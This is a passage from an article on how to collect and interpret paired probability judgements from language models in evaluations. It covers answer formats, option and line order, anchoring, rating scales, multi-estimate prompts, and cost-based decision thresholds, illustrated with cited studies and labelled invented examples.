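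Asking for numbers can also change what people do. In Windschitl's second experiment, 372 students read a description of Sally that fitted both a politician and a journalist, and one of Pat that fitted neither a teacher nor a librarian. Half could bet that Sally was a politician or that Pat was a teacher. The other half could bet that Sally was a journalist or that Pat was a librarian. Sally drew 70% of the bets. She should have drawn about half if each student's certainty about her two possible jobs summed to one, and likewise for Pat. When students wrote down probabilities before betting, Sally's share fell to 58%. Among those whose probabilities summed exactly to 100%, it fell from 64% to 50%.

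Windschitl's explanation is that dividing a fixed scale makes people weigh the evidence for both possibilities, which they otherwise often fail to do. The experiment gives evaluators a reason to collect a model's choices and probabilities in separate conversations, although it does not show that language models react the same way.

### Adding "Equal" and "Depends"

Evaluators can also let a model say that it favours neither option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 models in *Mind the Gap*, which studied the gap between the values that models endorse ("stated" values) and the values behind their choices ("revealed" values). To measure stated values, they asked which of two values should generally take priority, for every pair of 16 values such as privacy and truthfulness. To measure revealed values, they gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions.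 In some, for example, the model was an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values that supported it.

Each task produces a ranking of the 16 values. The researchers compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They ran the tasks as forced choices and again with "Equal" and "Depends" as extra answers.

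When answers such as "Depends" and "Equal" were available in the value comparisons, models used them in between 48.2% and 100% of cases. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", whereas Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal" about 70% of the time. A two-line format could record either answer as 0.50 and 0.50, although "Depends" means that the priority varies with the situation and "Equal" means that the options matter equally.

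The extra answers also changed the measured link between stated and revealed values:

| Answers allowed in value comparisons | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Four | Two | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Four | Four | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the second arrangement, this removed the value comparisons in which the model had no clear favourite, and the remaining comparisons predicted its choices better. In the third, it also removed many of the dilemmas, and for some Mistral models nearly all of them. The revealed ranking was then based on few choices, so the low correlation is weak evidence that these models act against their stated values.

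A model that gives a neutral answer may still have a preference. Whether privacy should take priority over security depends on the case, and a model trained to be cautious may pick "Depends" whenever it can. The study shows that the allowed answers can change the conclusion, but not which set of answers comes closest to the model's actual priorities.

### Answers that match no listed option

"Equal" and "Depends" still don't let a model propose a different course of action. In *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to explain in their own words what they would do in everyday dilemmas, and why. In one of the 10,000 Chinese-language scenarios, a pesticide dealer faces a government ban on his products, a father who opposes any change and rivals who threaten a boycott. Two other models then judged which of four listed actions, if any, fitted each answer.

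The share of answers that matched none of the listed actions ranged from 0.47% for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.54% for Doubao-seed-1.6. Hao and colleagues read 100 of these answers. In 62%, the model turned to formal channels, such as calling the police or going to court. The other 38% offered moral principles without practical steps. If the models had to write probabilities for the listed actions, the numbers would not show that a model favoured an unlisted action or had none to propose.

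The rates are low partly because the researchers tried to cover every realistic action when they wrote the options, and let each option combine several steps. A question with only two options would probably leave out more of those actions.

Free answers can also fit more than one option. In a scenario about a dangerous flood crossing, a model recommended taking a detour, contacting emergency services and stopping briefly somewhere safe to cool the patient down and monitor them. This answer fitted both the option of a detour with outside help and the option of a safe stop with temporary care. Hao and colleagues found that the two judges ranked the eight models differently when each answer could match only one option, but agreed on the ranking when an answer could match several.

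The bookkeeper's dilemma has a similar middle course. A model might advise speaking to the colleague first and telling the director if the colleague has not corrected the record by Friday. An even split between A and B would not convey that plan, and a reader could easily take the split for indecision.

### When a system has to act

A defender of forced answers can reply that deployed systems often have to act. Software that screens payments must release or hold each one, and "it depends" usually means the payment is held. The model's choice between the two is then the behaviour that matters, even if it has no strong preference.

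*Mind the Gap* gives this reply some support. The ranking from forced choices in the dilemmas correlated at about 0.7 with the priorities that Llama 3.1 405B volunteered, which would not happen if the choices were arbitrary. Mahajan and colleagues also accept that evaluators need conflicts between good values to learn which values a model puts first.

The reply works when the listed options are the only ones the system will have and one of them covers doing nothing. It fails if the system can also pass a case to a person, ask for more information or decline. Suppose the payment software sends every case with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human reviewer. It would then be wrong to count probabilities of 0.52 for "release" and 0.48 for "hold" as a decision to release, because the software would send that case to the reviewer.

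The test must also ask the question the same way the deployed system does. Suppose a program flags a claim when the probability of "yes" is above 0.5. Li and colleagues found 196 pairs in which such a program, using Qwen's token probabilities, would reject both a statement and its negation. Its action would therefore depend on which of the two the developer asked about.

The case for forcing an answer is weaker for the bookkeeper, because an assistant that advises a person can suggest a third course or ask what the grant's rules require. A forced choice between A and B would be a realistic test only for an agent that had to take one of those actions and could not ask.

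## How do the layout and wording of the format move the numbers?

Because a language model writes one token at a time, the first number in a two-line answer is already in place when the model writes the second. If x is the number on the first line and y the number on the second, the probability that the model writes a particular pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(y | x) is the probability of writing y after x. A model that obeys the sum-to-one rule always writes y = 1 − x, so any difference between runs comes from the first line. The order of the lines decides which option the model judges directly, and the other option gets the remainder.

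In Yamin and colleagues' heart-disease prompt, "No" comes first, so the "Yes" number they analyse is what remains after the "No" number is subtracted from the total. If "Yes" came first, the model would produce that number directly, and it might be different. There is reason to expect this, because when Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B opposite questions, the two probabilities it stated did not reliably sum to one.

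Rounding habits could widen the gap. Suppose a model tends to write 0.95 for outcomes it rates almost certain and 0.10 for those it rates very unlikely. It would write 0.95 and 0.05 when the likely option comes first, but 0.10 and 0.90 when the unlikely option comes first. If the model reasons before writing the lines, it may settle both numbers in its reasoning, in which case line order should matter less.

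The model's estimates could also depend on the order of the options in the question, the numbers in the sample answer, the values the model may use, the names of the labels, the choice between decimals and percentages, and how many estimates the model must give. Researchers have tested some of these much more thoroughly than others.

### Line order and option order

Direct tests of swapping the two lines are hard to find. The closest is *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which asked GPT-4o and a Claude model for prior probabilities (before some evidence), posterior probabilities (after it) and likelihoods (how probable the evidence would be if a claim were true or false). Asking for the likelihoods first instead of last substantially changed both models' estimates. Rewording one scenario, and changing the order in which it mentioned men and women, had no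 detectable effect on the posteriors. The effect of question order may not carry over to two lines that sum to one, because priors, posteriors and likelihoods are different quantities and a model can use one to work out another, while the two lines require it to work out only one quantity.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether the order of several estimates of the same probability matters. Some prompts put the best estimate above a list of further candidates, and some required the candidates in ascending order. Neither change had a confirmed effect across Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6. On problems with a calculable answer, putting the best estimate first changed the average error by −0.17 percentage points (interval −1.6 to 1.4), and ascending order changed it by 0.51 points (interval −0.8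 to 1.9). These averages can hide effects on single models. With ascending order, for example, the gap between Qwen3-8B's answers to two equivalent descriptions of the same problem grew by 4.3 points.

Another of Jhang's experiments shows that models give different probabilities in a single reply than in separate replies. The probability that two statements are both true cannot exceed the probability that either one is true. Jhang subtracted the model's probability for one statement from its probability for both, so a positive result breaks this rule. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the result was 2.3 to 3.4 points lower when the model gave all its probabilities in one reply than when it gave them separately. The models may have adjusted later numbers to fit earlier ones, or seeing the statements together may have made the rule more obvious.

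The order of the options in the question can also change a model's answer, separately from the order of the answer lines. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) measures how often the answer changes when the options are shuffled, using the token probabilities of the option letters. Shuffling changed the answer more often when the model was uncertain. With 20 options, it mostly affected which of the model's few highest-ranked options was chosen. When Qwen3-8B scored each option separately, its top three held 99.9% of the probability for 83% of the questions in one dataset and 93% in another. If stated probabilities behave the same way, option order should matter most for pairs near 0.50 and 0.50.

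### Does a 0.50/0.50 example pull answers to the middle?

Evaluators include a sample answer because it helps the model keep to the layout. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) describes a pilot with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. The model was supposed to give an answer on one line and a confidence from 0 to 100 on another. When the prompt contained the sample "Answer: pizza Confidence: 85", a program could read all five replies. Two templates with blank fields instead of sample values produced no readable replies in five attempts each. An even weaker model, SmolVLM, left out the confidence in 14 of 15 attempts across three templates. The pilot counted readable replies, so it doesn't show whether the sample moved the model's confidences closer to 85.

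A direct test of the 0.50/0.50 sample is also hard to find. The best available evidence concerns anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that came up earlier. Jhang gave models factual questions together with an irrelevant number, supposedly from a random-number generator, that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The model had to consider whether the truth was higher or lower before giving an estimate. Jhang's index compares the estimates under the two anchors:

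index = [ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that estimates moved in full proportion to it. With a single estimate, Qwen3-8B's index was about 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b's was 0.04. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so Qwen's estimates typically differed between the two anchors by a factor of about 2.15, and gpt-oss-120b's by about 1.03. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices.

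The numbers in a sample answer may therefore pull small models' estimates towards them but leave strong models' estimates unchanged. This comparison is loose, because Jhang's prompts made the model consider the anchor and a sample answer does not. However, a sample answer puts its number exactly where the model must write its own.

Copying is a particular problem when the sample answer is 0.50 and 0.50, because a copy looks the same as a real even split. In one of Jhang's experiments, where the problems contained percentages and the models answered on a scale from 0 to 100, 40 of 128 replies repeated a number from the problem. An unusual sample such as 0.37 and 0.63 would make copying easy to spot. Another solution is to show no number at all, as in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), where "For example" introduces a line with a placeholder for a number between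 0.0 and 1.0. The failures of Qwen2-VL-2B suggest that a placeholder may not work for very small models.

Evaluators can estimate the pull by trying different samples. Suppose a model would write u without a sample, and a sample value of e draws the answer part of the way towards itself:

answer = (1 − w) × u + w × e

Here w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for none to 1 for complete copying. In an invented example, the model gives option A 0.73 when the sample shows 0.80 for A, and 0.67 when the sample shows 0.20. The answers differ by 0.06 and the samples by 0.60, so w is 0.10. Solving for u, the answer without any pull, gives about 0.72. A 0.50/0.50 sample would then produce 0.70, a small error. The same pull would turn 0.99 into 0.94, because the error grows with the distance from 0.50. The formula assumes that w is the same for every sample value, which an evaluator can check by also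 running the 0.50/0.50 version.

### Round numbers and the choice of scale

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had models answer questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, then rate their confidence with a whole number. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each of the six main models used 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Between 89% and 97% of the ratings were multiples of five, which make up 21% of the scale.

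The values the models chose most often also overstated their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were correct. The preference for round numbers persisted under random sampling. At temperature 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's ratings on the general-knowledge questions were multiples of five.

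Dai and Wang then changed the scale. They compared the results by calculating how well confidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its ability at the task. A value of 1 means the confidence captured all the available information, and 0 means it captured none.

| Model | Most common rating on 0–100 | Efficiency on 0–5 | Efficiency on 0–20 | Efficiency on 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
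| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The 0–20 scale gave the best result for all seven models in this comparison, although the gain for GPT-5.2 was small. Unusual scales did not stop models from rounding. On a scale from 3 to 38, where 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, models still chose those multiples for 58% to 68% of their ratings. They also gave ratings outside the scale more often, and 21% of Qwen3-30B's ratings were clearly out of range.

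Raising the bottom of the scale also lowered efficiency. With a range from 60 to 100, models clustered their answers near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency dropped from 0.92 to 0.69. This matters for evaluators who ask a model to choose one of two options and then rate its confidence from 50 to 100, on the grounds that anything lower would favour the other option. Dai and Wang did not test 50 to 100, but efficiency had already fallen for most models at 40 to 100.

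Jhang's results favour the full scale from 0 to 100. The models solved problems that combine how common something is with how reliable the evidence for it is, so each answer had an exact correct value. In a first, exploratory experiment, Qwen3-8B's average error was 21 points on a scale from 0 to 7 and 33 on 0 to 100, while Gemma 4 26B's was 10.5 on 0 to 7 and 6.4 on 0 to 100. A preregistered experiment with four models gave a clearer result. Scales of 0–13 and 0–15 raised the average error by 6.8 points each when the problems contained percentages, and by 8.2 and 11.5 points respectively when they contained counts.

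On smaller scales, the models copied numbers from the problem in one or two replies, down from 40 of 128. But after Jhang converted every answer to a percentage and allowed a small margin, answers near the problem's numbers were about as common as before. The answers also got no closer to the correct probability.

The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Dai and Wang test whether higher confidence goes with right answers, which even a coarse scale can show. Jhang measures how close a number is to a known probability. On a scale from 0 to 13, a model that has worked out 50% must also convert it to 6.5, which adds a chance for error. A scale from 0 to 20 also requires conversion, but each step equals 5 percentage points.

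For a two-line format, steps of 0.05 correspond to the 0–20 scale and steps of 0.10 to the 0–10 scale. Models already use mostly multiples of five, so allowing only steps of 0.05 would remove little detail. The difference between one reply of 0.70 and another of 0.75 is a single step, so it means little. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 can also hide small effects. If a change in layout moves a model's judgement from 0.71 to 0.69, both round to 0.70. Repeated draws reveal such a shift only if the replies vary.

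### Labels, wording and number style

Dai and Wang used whole numbers throughout, and Jhang's one-line prompts asked for percentages, so neither study tests whether a model answers differently when it writes 0.70 instead of 70%. Two decimal places allow the same 101 values as whole percentages, but the tokens are different, and a model may produce different values more often. Results from one style are therefore only a rough guide to the other.

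These studies also include no clean test of label names, though related changes had effects. When Dai and Wang reversed the meanings of the two ends of the scale, GPT-5.2's efficiency dropped slightly. Jhang found a larger effect from the wording of the problem. Some versions gave the success rates of two groups and others gave the failure rates, but all asked for the overall probability of success. When four models gave a single direct estimate, their answers to the two kinds of version differed by 9.2 points on average. The gap disappeared when the models wrote out the arithmetic first. Changing the labels from "succeeds" and "does not succeed" to "does not fail" and "fails" could cause a similar shift.

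New wording can carry new information, so its effect on the probabilities is not always an error. *Hearsay or Fact?* gave models an extra piece of evidence that began either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second version moved the probabilities 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of 15 model configurations. A careful person would also discount an anonymous report. However, in the three main configurations, the probabilities moved in the wrong direction more often after a report, which discounting alone would not explain.

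### One estimate or five

*Hearsay or Fact?* also compares asking for one estimate with asking for five. A model read an image caption and gave the probability of a statement about the scene. In separate requests, it judged the same statement with an extra sentence that made it more or less likely. For example, news of a water festival makes it less likely that wet streets mean rain. Some prompts asked for a single percentage. Others asked for five percentages with weights that summed to one, and a program calculated the weighted average.

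| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Five estimates reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or less, or 95% or more) in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. The effect on movement, which is the average change in the direction that the extra sentence supports, ranged from a loss of 13.7 points to a gain of 0.5.

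Averaging explains some of this. Five equally weighted estimates of 100, 100, 100, 90 and 70 have a mean of 92, so a model can write 100 three times without giving an extreme answer. But the estimates also changed. For OLMo-2-7B, the estimate with the highest weight moved by about 5.5 points, versus 20.0 when the model gave a single number. The share of its answers that moved the wrong way after a supporting sentence rose from 17% to 41%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that share stayed at 6.7%.

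The dataset records which way each sentence should move the probability but not how far, so this experiment cannot show whether fewer extreme answers are an improvement or a loss of useful information.

Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* adds tasks with known answers, and the results are mixed. In one task, a model learned that an event had happened and then gave its probability, which should be 100%. When the model gave five estimates instead of one, the average error was 10.7 points larger for gpt-oss-120b and 4.2 points smaller for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Of the study's 45 planned tests, only this one for gpt-oss-120b showed a difference clearly above the minimum size that Jhang had decided in advance was worth attention.

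A later experiment separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. It used the same four models as the test of estimate order:

| What the model had to give | Average error, evidence problems | Average error, success and failure problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 points | 7.9 points |
| Several estimates | 7.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 points | 2.1 points |

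On the evidence problems, each additional demand made the answers worse. On the success and failure problems, asking for several estimates gave better answers than asking for one, but much of that gain came from Gemma, whose error fell by 31.5 points between the one-estimate and weighted versions.

Asking for weights raised the error on evidence problems by 2.75 points. For the replies that included weights, Jhang calculated the average with and without them, and the error differed by only 0.05 points. The increase therefore came from asking for the weights, not from using them. Adding another field to the two-line format, such as an overall confidence, may also change the original two numbers.

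### One confidence or a full distribution

Comparing a single confidence with a set of probabilities that sum to one is more relevant to the two-line format. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested three formats, in which a model gave either one answer with a confidence, two guesses with a confidence for each, or several possible answers with probabilities that had to sum to one. In the last two formats, the guess with the highest number counted as the answer. The Brier scores below are for three sets of multiple-choice questions, two medical and one on many subjects. Lower scores are better.

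| Model | One answer | Two guesses | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.426 | 0.392 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.264 | 0.225 | 0.178 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the scores improved because the confidences did. Wang and colleagues argue that giving a distribution makes the model consider alternatives before it gives a number, much as people become less overconfident when they consider the opposite.

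Asking for a distribution instead of a single confidence helped most where the single confidence was far too high. On the hardest medical questions, GPT-4.1 got about 40% right, and the distribution cut its Brier score from 0.559 to 0.309. On an easier medical set, where it got 94% right, its scores with the two formats were 0.056 and 0.059. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with the distribution on that easier set.

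Mathematics was an exception. On olympiad problems, the distribution lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73% to 67% and worsened its Brier score from 0.240 to 0.298. Wang and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step solution leads to one result and leaves few plausible alternatives to list. Training the model on the task with rewards for accurate confidence removed most of the disadvantage.

The researchers also tested removing the instruction that the probabilities must sum to one. GPT-4.1's score on the multiple-choice questions worsened from 0.163 to 0.236, but when they divided the same probabilities by their total, the score was 0.159, slightly better than with the instruction. Qwen3-4B scored 0.247 with the instruction, 0.393 without it, and 0.199 after the division. The scores therefore depend on having probabilities that sum to one, but the model need not do the adjustment.

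Renormalising afterwards, by dividing each number by the total, made GPT-4.1's confidences slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the effect was larger on questions without listed options. Wang and colleagues found that renormalising helped only on hard tasks, where the models spread their numbers more evenly and it reduced their overconfidence.

Jhang found a similar result with three exhaustive options. The average error after renormalising was 8.7 points when the prompt required a total of 100%, 7.4 points without that requirement, and 7.0 points with a separate request for each option. The improvement from dropping the requirement was barely statistically reliable, and Jhang could not confirm that the models picked the right option more often. The requirement also did not bring the totals closer to 100%, as they averaged 102.6% with it and 101.1% without it. Each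 option's figure was a weighted average of several estimates, which makes the task harder than writing one number per line.

These results come from questions with more than two options, and a distribution may help less with two. A model that writes 0.95 for A can get 0.05 for B by subtraction, without assessing B at all. An evaluator could leave out the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1, record the total and then renormalise. That would also preserve the evidence of inconsistency that the rule hides, but someone would first need to check whether the results for three or more options carry over to two.

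### A crossed test of formats

Layout effects differ between models and tasks, so evaluators have to measure them for each system they test. They have long done this only rarely. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that evaluations usually gave every model one or very few instruction templates per task, and called for tests with many. In *Mind Your Format* (2024), Llama 2 70B judged whether film reviews were positive with an average accuracy of 0.83 when given one template, and a spread of 0.14 between runs. Averaging the predictions from five templates raised its accuracy to 0.95 and cut the spread to 0.01.

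*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) treats the prompt as part of an experiment's design. The researcher fixes a set of presentation rules in advance, each covering the instruction, the order and formatting of the evidence, and the permitted answers. The researcher then applies every rule to every case. Fixing the rules first prevents the researcher from trying prompts until one gives a pleasing result.

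For a two-line format, the rules could combine four features:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Option order in the question | A first; B first |
| Line order in the answer | A's line first; B's line first |
| Sample answer | A 0.20 and B 0.80; A 0.50 and B 0.50; A 0.80 and B 0.20 |
| Number style | Decimals; percentages |

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 prompts. With five draws from each, a question takes 120 requests. Every option should keep its label in all versions, so that changing its position doesn't also change its label. A second run with the labels swapped would show whether the labels affect the numbers.

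Suppose option A gets an average probability of 0.70 when it comes first in both the question and the answer, and 0.58 when it comes second in both. The mean of the two layouts is (0.70 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.64. The order effect is (0.70 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.06, the amount by which A's probability rises above the mean when it comes first and falls below it when it comes second. An evaluator who used only the first layout would report 0.70 and miss the order effect.

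This swap moves A in two places at once, so it cannot show which move matters. The crossed test adds the two mixed layouts. The results might be:

| | A's line first | A's line second |
|---|---|---|
| A first in the question | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| A second in the question | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The row averages are 0.68 and 0.60, so the order in the question moves the result by 0.04 either way from the overall average of 0.64. The column averages are 0.66 and 0.62, so line order moves it by 0.02 either way. The two effects add up to the 0.06.

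Repeated draws are necessary because the replies vary. If single replies have a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the heart-disease study, five draws from each of two layouts give an order effect with a standard error of about 0.03, so an effect of 0.06 could be partly due to chance. The full design has 120 replies, which split evenly in any two-way comparison, and the standard error drops to 0.10/√120, or about 0.009.

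The pull of the sample answer is harder to measure. With 40 replies to one question for each of the two uneven samples, the standard error of w is about 0.04, which is too large to detect a pull of 0.10 with much confidence. Averaging over 50 questions would reduce the standard error to about 0.005.

The evaluator should calculate the effect for each question before averaging. If listing A first adds 0.10 to its probability on half of the questions and subtracts 0.10 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the layout changes every answer. Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about other questions, so Dixon keeps all measurements of a case together in the analysis.

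Averaging over layouts cancels an order effect only if the layouts balance the orders, and it cannot remove a bias that all 24 prompts share. The average may also not match the result from any prompt that people use. If a deployed system always lists A first, its behaviour corresponds to 0.70 rather than 0.64. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that confidence measurements of open models change with the surrounding prompt even when the answer stays the same. It recommends checking confidence scores under the prompt in which people will use them.

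## How do two numbers become one measured decision?

A results table usually shows decisions, such as the share of dilemmas in which a model chose option A. An evaluator who has collected pairs of probabilities, say 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B, therefore needs a rule for converting each pair into a decision.

Under majority rule, the option with the higher probability counts as the decision. The pair becomes one full vote for A, just as 0.99 and 0.01 would. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a benchmark of moral judgements about pictures, samples a model's answer repeatedly, treats the most probable option as the model's preference, and uses accuracy as the main score.

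Evaluators who use averaging keep the 0.64 and take the mean over all questions. They can also average within a question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes giving a model the same scenario in several equivalent forms and weighting each form equally.

A random draw picks A with probability 0.64 and B otherwise. The expected share of A is the mean of the probabilities, so drawing gives the same result as averaging, plus noise (a standard deviation of about 0.05 for 100 questions at 0.64). Drawing is useful when a simulation needs one definite act per case. If 1,000 simulated shoppers all give a brand 0.64, all of them buy it under majority rule, but only about 640 do under a random draw. Using a random draw assumes that the model would choose at the rates it states, which evaluators have to test separately.

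The last method is to use a threshold. The evaluator counts the answer as a decision to act if the probability reaches a level that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. With two options, majority rule is the same as a threshold of 0.5, apart from exact ties.

### A threshold set by costs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, derive the threshold for a choice between acting and holding back when an event is uncertain. Acting is right if the event is real, and holding is right if it is not. The two mistakes have different costs:

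| | Event is real | Event is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | c(false positive) |
| Hold | c(false negative) | 0 |

If p is the probability of the event, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c(false positive), and holding has an expected cost of p × c(false negative). Acting is at least as cheap when

(1 − p) × c(false positive) ≤ p × c(false negative)

Adding p × c(false positive) to both sides gives

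c(false positive) ≤ p × (c(false positive) + c(false negative))

and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold:

p ≥ c(false positive) / (c(false positive) + c(false negative))

The right-hand side is 0.5 only when the false-positive cost is half of the total, which means that the two costs are equal.

In one of the paper's cases, a student may drop out. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold for giving support is a dropout probability of 100/1,100, or about 0.091. If a model gives a probability of 0.20, the expected cost is 0.8 × 100 = 80 with support and 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 without it. The student should therefore get support, although majority rule would record a prediction that the student stays. Swapping the two costs would raise the threshold to about 0.909.

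If correct actions have costs other than the zeros in the table, the evaluator subtracts the lowest cost in each column from both entries in that column, then applies the formula to the results. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule for two or more options, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost.

Software often applies a threshold of 0.5 anyway. This is the default for two-class predictions in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* calls it "most likely not optimal". In the guide's example, mistaking a bad credit risk for a good one costs five times as much as the opposite mistake. A lender with those costs should treat an applicant as a bad risk if the probability that they are one is at least 1/6, or about 0.17.

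Adding a third action, sending the case to a person, changes the formula. Suppose this action has a penalty of 1 and a wrong automatic action has a penalty of 10. Acting with confidence c then has an expected penalty of 10 × (1 − c), which is no more than 1 when c is at least 0.9. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this threshold on Portuguese requests. With probabilities from Jev, the commercial decision model, the penalty was 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to part of the data. With raw probabilities from another model, Laya, it was 0.99, about the same as sending every item to a person. Rescaling Laya's probabilities lowered the penalty to 0.79.

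A threshold calculated from costs therefore works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues describe an alternative for medical triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026). If missing an emergency is ten times as costly as an unnecessary referral, a system with accurate probabilities should refer anyone whose chance of an emergency exceeds 1 in 11. Most of the models they tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities but ranked patients well, so the researchers set each model's threshold to the value that minimised the total cost on cases doctors had already reviewed. For example, if about 1 in 11 of the patients to whom a model gives 0.30 turn out to be emergencies, the right threshold for that model is about 0.30. This works as long as the relationship between the model's probabilities and the outcomes stays stable.

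An evaluator can apply the threshold to the two numbers after the model reports them, which avoids relying on the model to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. The open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) barely followed such thresholds.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) points out that a small error in a probability changes the decision if it crosses the threshold, while a larger error that stays on the same side may not. Suppose the student's true chance of dropping out is 0.10 and the model writes 0.08. The college then withholds support, at an expected cost of 100 instead of 90. If the true chance is 0.50 and the model writes 0.90, the error is twenty times as large, but the decision stays the same. A model with a better Brier score can therefore lead to worse decisions.

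Like the Brier score, the formula needs a fact that settles which answer was right. The bookkeeper's dilemma has no such fact, so there are no false positives whose harm could be weighed. If the pair expresses how strongly the considerations favour each action, the model has presumably weighed the possible harms already, and it is reasonable to count the larger number as its decision. If the pair expresses a belief about a fact, such as whether the director would find out anyway, someone still has to decide how bad each kind of error would be. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the cutoff for labelling a text toxic "a policy determination".

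### How the rule can reverse a ranking

The choice of rule can change which of two models appears to favour an option more. In this invented example, two models state a probability for option A in four dilemmas:

| | Dilemma 1 | Dilemma 2 | Dilemma 3 | Dilemma 4 | Average | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% A |
| Model Y | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.725 | 75% A |

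Y favours A more when the numbers are averaged, but X favours A more under majority rule. If option A were "tell the truth", one paper could report X as the more honest model and another could report Y, using the same eight numbers.

Majority rule uses only one threshold, and other thresholds give different results. At 0.60, X never chooses A, while Y still does in 75% of the dilemmas. A probability of 0.55 passes 55% of the possible thresholds between 0 and 1, so a model's average probability equals its share of decisions for A, averaged over every threshold.

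Random draws match the average only in the long run. If the evaluator draws one decision per dilemma, Y gets more A decisions than X about 57% of the time, the same number 30% of the time, and fewer 13% of the time.

X's majority score is also sensitive to small changes in probability. If a change of layout lowered each of X's probabilities from 0.55 to 0.49, its majority score would fall from 100% to zero, while its average would fall by only 0.06. The same 0.06 drop in each of Y's probabilities would leave its majority score at 75%.

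The better rule depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a deployed system will always take the option with the higher number, the majority score correctly predicts that X will choose A every time. If the evaluator wants to know how strongly the models lean towards A, the majority score is misleading because it treats X's slight preference as equal to Y's near-certainty. Neither summary shows that Y leans the other way in one dilemma, which may be the most important fact about Y. Publishing the individual pairs lets readers see this and apply their own rule.

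Rankings also reverse with real data. Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing a "judge", a language model that rates the output of other models. Evaluators commonly reduce several people's ratings of a text to one correct label and pick the judge that agrees with it most often. The alternative methods in the study allow for texts with more than one reasonable rating. The best judges by the common approach could be among the worst by these methods. When five commercial models rated toxic comments, the judge that the common approach selected performed 34% worse than the one the alternative selected. The conversion rule does not explain the whole gap, because people and models also resolved ambiguous cases differently when they had to pick one answer.

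### Exact ties

Majority rule gives no answer for a pair of 0.50 and 0.50. Ties are likely with stated probabilities, because models mostly write multiples of 0.05, and they are rare with token probabilities, which have many more decimal places. Suppose a model favours A in 45 of 100 dilemmas, favours B in 35 and splits evenly in 20:

| Treatment of ties | Share of A |
|---|---|
| 0.50 or more counts as A | 65% |
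| Only more than 0.50 counts as A | 45% |
| Half a vote for each option | 55% |
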